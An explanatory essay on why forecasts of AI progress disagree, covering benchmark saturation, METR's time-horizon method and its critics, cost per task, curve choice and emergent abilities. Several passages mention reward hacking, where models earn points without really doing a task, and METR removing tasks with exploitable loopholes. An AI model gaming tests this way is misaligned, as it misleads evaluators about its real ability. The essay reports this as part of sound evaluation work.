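# Why forecasts of AI progress are contested: how the choice of benchmarks and cost measures shapes the trend

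## What does a forecast of AI progress rest on?

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do, or what they will cost, at some later date. For most forecasts, researchers give successive AI models the same tasks, plot each model's result against its release date, and extend a line through the points into the future. The method is simple, but it leaves a lot of room for disagreement about where the line should go.

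The pace of AI progress was still disputed in late 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, a Californian group that tests AI models, that the length of task the models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) showed the company's internal capability index rising steadily and found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) objected that the best-known charts, including METR's, badly overstate what AI achieves in real research work.

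These claims conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different tasks and scales, and Naam asks a different question from the other two.

### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI models. MMLU, released in 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions on history, genetics, international law and many other subjects. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly, and random guessing scores about 25%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. That left little room for improvement, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%.

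MMLU had reached saturation, the point at which the best models score too high for a benchmark to distinguish between them. A chart of MMLU scores alone would show AI progress nearly stopping in 2024. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that MMLU's lead author helped write, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. This test gets around saturation, but nobody can work out how 44.7% on it compares with 90.2% on MMLU. METR addressed this by putting very easy and very hard tasks on a single scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

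A frontier model ranks among the most capable at the time of its release, but that status does not last. Google's Gemini 3.1 held the record on Humanity's Last Exam in April 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports that by the end of September Google's new model had scored 53 on an index the firm compiles, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Some models answer at once, but a reasoning model has learned in training to write out long intermediate reasoning first. For example, if it is asked how many working days fall between two dates, it works through the weeks and holidays in writing before it answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024.

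Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce a model, and the developer pays for it once. Training a network of the same size on twice as much text takes about twice the compute. Inference compute is the amount of calculation used each time the finished model runs, so somebody pays for it with every task. Reasoning models made this cost much larger. It also varies from model to model. On the Artificial Analysis index, Gemini 4 Argon generated an average of 62,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate) per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 for the same score of 53. Token counts are only a rough guide, since a larger model does more calculation for each token.

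### Straight lines and doubling times

Equal steps along a linear axis add the same amount each time (1, 2, 3, 4), while equal steps along a logarithmic axis multiply by the same amount (1, 10, 100, 1,000). The choice of axis matters a lot for AI measurements because they grow so quickly. Lee gives METR's time horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On a linear chart 20 centimetres tall with 12 hours at the top, GPT-4 sits about one millimetre above the bottom, GPT-5 at 5 centimetres and Opus 4.6 at 20. Someone glancing at that chart would think there had been almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump. A logarithmic axis spreads out the early models, and the trend looks much closer to a straight line.

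If a quantity starts at *a* and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it equals *a* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Its logarithm is log *a* + *t* × (log 2)/*d*, which is a straight line in *t*. So a straight line on a logarithmic axis means exponential growth, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is shrinking. People who say that AI progress is "accelerating" sometimes mean this, and sometimes mean only that the curve looks steep on a linear chart.

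Doubling times are easier to compare as yearly growth factors. A doubling time of *d* months corresponds to a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year. METR's older estimate of 7 months gives a factor of about 3.3, and a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 10. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the starting value by about 11 and the faster rate by about 100. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on an earlier update of METR's figures, makes the same conversion and puts growth at roughly 3 times a year before 2024 and 10 times a year since.

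A forecaster can extend a past trend and then adjust the result by judgement. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made this way in January 2026, when the longest time horizon on METR's tasks was about 5 hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Results from recent models suggested a faster rate, so Cotra raised the central guess to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The forecast depends almost entirely on the chosen rate. Starting from 5 hours, a 7-month doubling time gives about 16 hours after a year, while a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 50.

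### Five choices behind a trend line

To calculate a rate of progress, a forecaster must first choose the tasks, the scale, the models to include, the budget for each model, and the kind of curve to fit.

The choice of tasks can affect whether AI progress appears to be speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. In programming and mathematics, a computer can often check answers automatically, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones (a method called reinforcement learning), and they have deliberately done so. An analyst who charts only tasks of this kind may be charting the part of AI that companies have worked on hardest. However, the WeirdML result is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about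 a year of its data comes from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change of pace with any confidence.

The scale is harder to choose, because it is not clear that a right one exists. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) points out that calling a new model a "big leap" presupposes an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. AI capability has no such scale. Lewis compares two popular graphs. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks, rises in a shallow straight line, while the graph of time horizons curves upward. If METR's figures are read literally in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) is bigger than all the AI progress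 before it. The two models came out two and a half months apart, and the step between them is a little more than one doubling.

Lewis's objection is strong against claims about how much better one model is than another, but much weaker against a forecast that some model will pass a particular test by a particular date, because anyone can check that forecast without making such a comparison.

The choice of which models to chart can make a leap appear or vanish. Gemini 4 Argon scored 23 points more than Google's previous model larger than its Flash class, so a chart of Google's larger models jumps in September 2026, but a chart of the best model from any company does not move at that point because GPT-6 Astra had already scored 53. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew one of METR's graphs with public models only, then with only Anthropic's Opus family, then with only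 the largest family available at each date. dprkay already expected a one-off jump when the larger Mythos family arrived, followed by a moderate acceleration, and found that this matched the data quite well if the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay accepted that METR's assessment had rebutted a jump with no change of slope.

A limit on cost per task can change which model ranks first. Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra at their highest reasoning settings, and both scored 53, with Argon costing $1.99 per task and Astra $3.26. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 at about $0.74 per task. An analyst who allowed at most a dollar per task would have to exclude Argon and Astra at these settings and would chart Sol instead. A model's price can also change while the model stays the same. Google was selling Argon at a 50% launch discount, and when the discount ends,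 Argon's cost per task will rise to $3.98. It will go from about 40% cheaper than Astra to about 20% more expensive.

A forecast also depends on the choice of curve. An exponential grows without limit, while an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, starts out like an exponential and then flattens. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the total number of cases in an epidemic as the classic example: infections multiply until most people have had the disease, then slow because few people are left to infect. The two curves look almost identical at first, so early data cannot show which one is right or where the bend will come.

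*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data, using the formula *h* = γ · σ(δ₁ · *d* + δ₂). Here *h* is a model's time horizon, *d* is now its release date, and σ is a standard S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. γ sets the ceiling, δ₁ the steepness, and δ₁ and δ₂ together the date of the bend. On this fit, recent models lie on the nearly straight middle part of the S, past the exponential beginning. The paper concedes that a plateau may not come, and says it aims to locate the turning point, not to forecast accurately. The fit minimises squared errors in the horizon itself, so missing a recent model by an hour adds far more to the error than getting an early model, with a horizon of a few minutes, completely wrong. A handful of late points therefore determines where the bend falls. The paper dates from February 2026, and that November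 METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which does not look like flattening.

A forecast can depend on whether the analyst limits the cost of each task. Suppose a company releases one model a year for three years, and two analysts, Ana and Ben, test all three on the same 100 tasks. Ana sets no limit and records best scores of 40, 55 and 80, at costs of $1, $5 and $40 a task. The gains are 15 points and then 25, so she reports that progress is speeding up. Ben holds every model to $1 a task, records 40, 50 and 60, and reports steady progress of ten points a year. Neither has made a mistake. For the fourth year, Ben forecasts 70. Ana expects the gain to grow by another ten points, but that would give a score of 115 out of 100, so she will have to fit a different curve.

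### Three questions that get confused

Ana and Ben are answering different questions. Ana wants to know what the best model can do at any price. That is the right question for a feat that only has to happen once, because a mathematical proof, for example, is just as valid if it cost a fortune to find. Ben is close to asking what a given ability costs, which has more to do with how many people will use it. The usual measure of this is price at fixed performance, the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score. Progress on either question can come without progress on the other, since a company can set a record by spending more on each task, or cut the price of an old ability without setting a record.

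Neither analyst has learned what AI does in actual work. Benchmark tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to mark. Lee observes that a workplace task tends to be connected to other tasks and involve other people, that its goals may change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether it was done well. Naam points out that evaluators need tasks a machine can mark as passed or failed, which biases benchmarks towards clear-cut problems.

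Each question has a different answer for the launch of Gemini 4 Argon. The model set no new record on the Artificial Analysis index, but it lowered the price of a score of 53 for the selected users who had access, while the discount lasted. The index scores provide no direct evidence of its effect on anyone's work.

The late-2026 dispute can be sorted out in much the same way. METR's doubling time and Google DeepMind's index both measure what models can do, but on different tasks and scales, so the index can gain the same number of points each year while the time horizon multiplies. Naam's complaint is about actual work, where a model may perform far worse than on benchmarks. Lee thinks this gap could widen as models take on tasks that last weeks or months, partly because employers already struggle to judge work of that length when people do it.

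## How is the length of task that AI can do measured, and how firm is the trend?

METR measures time horizons in hours of human work, so a model with a 4-hour horizon does not itself spend four hours on a task. AI agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

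METR published the first version of the measure in March 2025, with 170 tasks. Sixty-six came from SWAA, a set of single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take about a minute to 30 hours. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that take about eight hours.

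In Daniel Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher describes some of the tasks. One of the easiest is to pick, from a few file names, the file likely to contain a password. A mid-range task might be to write 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small data file, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the hardest is to repair a neural network after somebody has scrambled its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words. Machine-learning engineers need about eight hours to do that decently.

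METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. METR excludes failed attempts and, if several people succeed at a task, takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people who took 1 hour and 4 hours, that is the square root of 1 × 4, or 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. Rein says METR does this because a few very slow people would otherwise dominate the result. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task for errors.

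Next, METR gives each task to the model six times. Each run has a limit on tokens and time, and the model works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and see the results. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, where a model gets points without really doing the task, and rescore the runs where they find it.

The third step is to fit a curve. METR assumes that a model's log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by the same amount each time the human time doubles:

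log-odds of success = β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are zero, so the chance of success is 50%. The equation gives an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, and fitting it means finding the *h* and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

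Suppose the fit gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling. A 2-hour task is one doubling shorter, so the log-odds of success are 0.7 and the chance of success is 67%. On an 8-hour task it is 33%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of about 1.39. Dividing by 0.7 gives almost exactly two doublings, so the 80% horizon is about 1 hour. With a slope of 1.4, it would be about 2 hours.

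The 80% horizon is less trustworthy than this calculation suggests. In a list of the method's limits published for METR in January 2026, Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, pointed out that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. If a model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the fitted curve gets flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though the model has improved. Jonas Moss argues in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

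A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line through the models that led the field when they came out. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

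### What changed between March 2025 and November 2026

In March 2025 the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes. METR has changed its tasks twice since then.

| Date | Tasks | Longest horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170, of which 14 take 8 hours or more | about 1 hour | 7 months since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 228, of which 31 take 8 hours or more | 5 hours 20 minutes | 131 days since 2023, 89 days since 2024 |
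| November 2026 | new, much longer and more open-ended tasks added | 27 hours | 3.6 months |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that made them easy to reward-hack. It also moved to new software for running the tests.

The doubling time for the full period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models released before 2023. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A fairly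 modest change of tasks therefore shortened the recent doubling time by a fifth, even though the same group used the same method.

The rough agreement between the two versions is weaker support than it seems. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks and 1,707 runs that appear in both, so the second version does not independently replicate the first.

By spring 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), while Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

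METR responded to this with its November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the group added tasks estimated to take humans far longer, and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement and have no automatic check. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Their doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the two recent rates in the January version. Most of the drop in doubling time from 7 months had therefore appeared by January.

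Horizons from different versions are not fully consistent. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, a doubling time of 3.6 months would put the best model at about 56 hours eight months later, twice what METR found. Opus 4.6's true horizon may have been nearer the bottom of its interval, since 5.3 hours would grow to about 25 over the same eight months. Or the new tasks may be harder for AI than older tasks of the same length. Either way, estimating the growth rate within one version is safer than comparing a number from February with one from November.

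### How much depends on a few tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the forum user shash42, observed that the best models of 2025 had horizons between 1 and 4 hours, and that the original task set had only 14 tasks of that length. With so few tasks, a handful of failures can noticeably lower a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks lasting 1 to 2 hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between 2 and 4 hours, which lowered the fitted curve. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspected that Anthropic had held back on training the model in cybersecurity for safety reasons, which would have reduced its measured horizon.

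HCAST had also described every task publicly. A company that wanted a longer horizon could train on similar problems, and shash42 thought companies were already doing something close to this because they wanted to sell good coding models. METR largely accepts this. Rein told Filan it was basically legitimate to worry that METR tests AI where developers have concentrated their efforts. Kwa adds that this makes it very hard to build automatically scored tasks that do not overestimate what models do in real work.

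shash42 had another suspicion, that the exponential trend was a by-product of the logistic curve. Using only each model's overall accuracy and a fixed slope of 0.7, the post reproduced the straight line on the logarithmic chart. In the replies, a METR employee who was speaking personally swapped the logistic curve for a cruder one and still got exponential growth. Another reader had estimated horizons without assuming any overall shape for the curve, by looking only at tasks close to each length. The intervals widened somewhat and the trend stayed about the same.

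The METR employee explained the pattern differently. The lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and models' raw scores on them improve at a roughly steady rate, so each gain in score multiplies the horizon. A commenter put the overall scores at 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Their horizons on the original tasks were 94, 138 and 289 minutes. shash42 was right that the horizon contains little information beyond the score and the lengths of the tasks. That is a reason to debate which scale to use, but the improvement in scores is still real.

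Because there are so few long tasks, the estimate for any one model is very uncertain. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR gets these intervals by bootstrapping. Many times over, it draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing one, with some tasks appearing more than once and others not at all, and fits the curve again. The width of the interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the set. Kwa wrote of having no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little sense in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. The long tasks added in the January version brought the top of the interval down from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

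Small technical choices also affect individual models' horizons. On the same tasks, the change in testing software raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when a program fits a curve. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

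### Whose time is it?

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the human timings behind the measure are too poor to support any useful conclusion. METR recruited HCAST's 140 engineers mainly through its staff's professional networks. The 2025 measure used 286 successful attempts, or about three per task by Witkin's calculation. METR paid the engineers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed. Witkin argues that most of them would therefore have earned more by working slowly.

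There is better evidence that the times are too long. METR reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On problems from METR's own codebase, the METR engineers who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors.

METR agrees that its task times are probably longer than people would need for similar work in their own jobs. It says a 2-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little or no background knowledge could do in 2 hours. The definition is reasonable, but newspaper readers who see "tasks that take humans five hours" are unlikely to picture a freelancer on an unfamiliar project. Witkin's complaint about how people read the chart is therefore stronger than the complaint that the chart contains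 no information.

Other choices lower the estimated horizons. METR ignores people's failed attempts, but someone giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. Rein said that METR would need more attempts per task to use this information well, and Kwa said that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failures in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, models' estimated horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

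Witkin also doubts that the tasks resemble real work. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as changing conditions and mistakes that cannot be undone, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. That figure is out of date, since it comes from March 2025, when the best horizon was an hour, but models may still do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones. About a third of the HCAST task families that Witkin could check had public solutions, which models may have seen in training. This would inflate the horizons, but it would change the trend only if newer models benefited more than older ones, which is possible because they train on more recent data.

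*The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether time can measure difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call Amundsen's feat three-fifths as hard. This objection is right in general, but within METR's tasks, the time humans take is strongly linked to difficulty for AI. A reader of shash42's post calculated a rank correlation of −0.90 between human time and models' average success, where −1 would mean that every longer task was harder for AI. Without the very short SWAA tasks, the correlation was −0.71.

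The link between a task's length and a model's success does not hold everywhere. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether the model succeeded. Kwa admits not knowing why.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use. Individual results were noisy, but together they suggested that horizons grow in a similar way across fields, even though their lengths differ greatly. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Witkin replied in a comment at Transformer that these benchmarks have the same faults as METR's, because many of their human times are guesses and AI companies train hard on all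 of them. That is a fair reason not to count each benchmark as separate confirmation of the trend.

### Is an hour always the same step?

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes the task harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption using the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. They then fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, to see how difficulty rises with human time.

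The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes them 3. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

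To test their version, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, fitted the curves on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Their two statistical models were more accurate than a METR-style fit on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of their new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincided. The correction therefore affects the middle of the chart, where horizons rose from minutes towards an hour, much more than its recent end.

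They also found that a model's six attempts at a task provide less information than six independent results would. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Running a model more often on the same tasks does little to reduce the uncertainty, and only new tasks help much.

Item response theory gives each model an ability score without reference to hours. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than the horizons from their own improved method did. METR's line therefore seems to summarize well how models' ability on these tasks has grown, even if the label in hours is a little off. However, Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same pattern. Difficulty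 might level off again or rise steeply for tasks longer than a day, and METR's usual fit would not reveal it.

Redefining the horizon changes the rate much more than any of these corrections. Because people, like models, fail more often on longer tasks, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's contractors. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Part of the difference follows from the definition, because a model that beat people at every length would have an infinite horizon. The measure also relies heavily on the contractors' failures, which Kwa considers poor evidence.

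### Why the slope is firmer than the points, and what could bend it

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, from late November 2026, tested how much errors in the human times could affect the results. METR treats each task's human time as exact, while ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of attempts, the failures, and the tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons were much less stable. If METR's contractors were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

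The slope of the trend depends on the ratios between models' horizons, so it would not change if every human time in METR's data were too long by the same factor. If that factor were five, GPT-4's horizon would fall from 4 minutes to 48 seconds and Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 2.4 hours, but the second would still be 180 times the first. The line would be lower on the chart, but even this has a limited effect on dates. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at METR's latest rate.

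Witkin rejects this defence because the errors may be larger for longer tasks. An expert can hardly be much faster than a contractor at a ten-second task, but might need only two hours for a task that takes a contractor ten. If so, the long tasks are shorter than METR estimates, and horizons have grown more slowly than the chart shows.

Kwa replies that the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error of this kind would not change the doubling time much. That range is about 13.3 doublings. If the error grows evenly on the logarithmic scale, from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of 5 on the longest, it removes 2.3 of those doublings, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 8.5 months. With a factor of 18, the largest gap METR found between its contractors and its own engineers, it becomes about 10 months. So if Witkin is right, the long-run trend could be noticeably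 slower, but even on these harsh assumptions horizons would still more than double every year.

Errors in estimated task length would affect the recent trend more because it covers a smaller range of horizons. In the January version, horizons rose from about 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings. If METR had overstated the length of 5-hour tasks by a factor of 2 compared with 4-minute ones, the doubling time since 2023 would be about 155 days instead of 131. With a factor of 5, it would be about 200 days, close to the 7 months that METR first reported for the whole period since 2019.

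An error of this kind could easily go unnoticed, because in the January version METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and the other 26 times were estimates. Random mistakes in those estimates would largely cancel out, and Kwa reports that adding such noise to the data had little effect. But if the estimates were consistently too high or too low, METR could misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025, a point Kwa credits to Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR.

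Nobody can tell from the existing data whether METR's times for long tasks are too long or too short. Witkin expects these tasks to take less time than METR's figures indicate. ErnestScribbler suggests the opposite could be true, because METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger contractors. The times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the rest, and the true doubling time would be even shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

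Timing more people on long tasks would help with both, but it is expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, getting two human times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

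## Can the same results show progress slowing, steady or speeding up?

Yes, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose AI models work through a job one step at a time. The best model in year 0 gets half its steps wrong, and each later year's best model makes half as many errors per step as the previous year's.

| Year | Error on one step | Accuracy on one step | Halvings of error | Steps finished without error half the time |
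|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 3 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 93.8% | 4 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 5 | 21.8 |

If ε is the error on one step, accuracy is 1 − ε. The number of halvings, log₂(1/ε), is how many times 100% must be halved to reach ε. The last column is the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing in a row. A model that gets each step right with probability 1 − ε completes *n* steps in a row with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which equals one half when *n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε). For small errors, *n* is close to 0.69/ε, so halving the error roughly doubles the number of steps.

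An analyst who charts accuracy sees yearly gains of 25, 12.5, 6.3 and 3.1 points, and reports that progress is running out. The error rate halves exactly once a year, so an analyst who counts halvings sees steady progress. The number of steps slightly more than doubles every year, which looks like rapid acceleration on a linear chart.

The choice of column also changes the forecast for year 5 if each analyst draws a straight line through the last two points. The accuracy line reaches 100%, which would mean a model that never makes a mistake. The line through the halvings reaches 6 halvings, or 98.4% accuracy and runs of 44 steps. The line through the steps reaches 33 steps, or 97.9% accuracy.

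The formula for the last column appears in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025), which argues that tests made of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing. The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that steps are independent, and that a model never recovers from a mistake. The paper's own experiments show that the first assumption can fail. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came in. Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted errors in the model's earlier answers. Planted errors did not have this effect on reasoning models.

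In the same study, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, while Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432. If those are the lengths at which each model succeeds half the time, the formula gives accuracies of about 99.97% and 99.84% per step. The two models would look practically equal on a chart of per-step accuracy, although GPT-5 could carry out almost five times as many steps.

### Sudden jumps

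Suppose that a task takes ten steps and counts as completed only if all ten are right. The models in the table would complete 0.1%, 5.6%, 26%, 52% and 73% of such tasks. If the test had only a few dozen tasks, the first model would probably score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported many "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the apparent jumps in ability came mainly from the scoring. They had models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When an answer had to match exactly, accuracy jumped with model size. When they scored the same answers by how many characters were wrong, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even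 the smallest models did better than chance on exact answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

Later research found jumps that this explanation does not cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and found a tipping point on two exam-style benchmarks. The tipping point remained when models were scored on the probability they assigned to the correct answer, a score that can rise gradually. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained from different random starting points. Their results on an addition task fell into separate clusters, even with a continuous score. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse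 Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that changing a few attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model uses, can bring out an ability before it would have appeared in training.

Researchers also dispute what should count as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that four models of increasing size with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, which seems right. The smoother score is also not always more useful, since an accountant needs every digit of a total to be correct.

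### Better, but by how much?

Every column in the table ranks the five models in the same order, and the columns differ only in the gaps between models. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the standard terms for this distinction in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). An ordinal scale shows only order, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, the relative sizes of the gaps are also meaningful. To preserve them, we can only multiply all the values by a positive constant and add another constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

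*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) sets out the rule Stevens drew from this, which is to use only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another. Converting accuracy into steps preserves the order of the models but changes the spacing, so the gains get bigger in only one of the two columns. If AI ability is only ordinal, both columns are legitimate, and whether the gains are getting bigger depends on the choice of column as well as on the models. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, classes leaderboards as ordinal for this reason. Training time and energy use, by contrast, have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model used twice as much as another.

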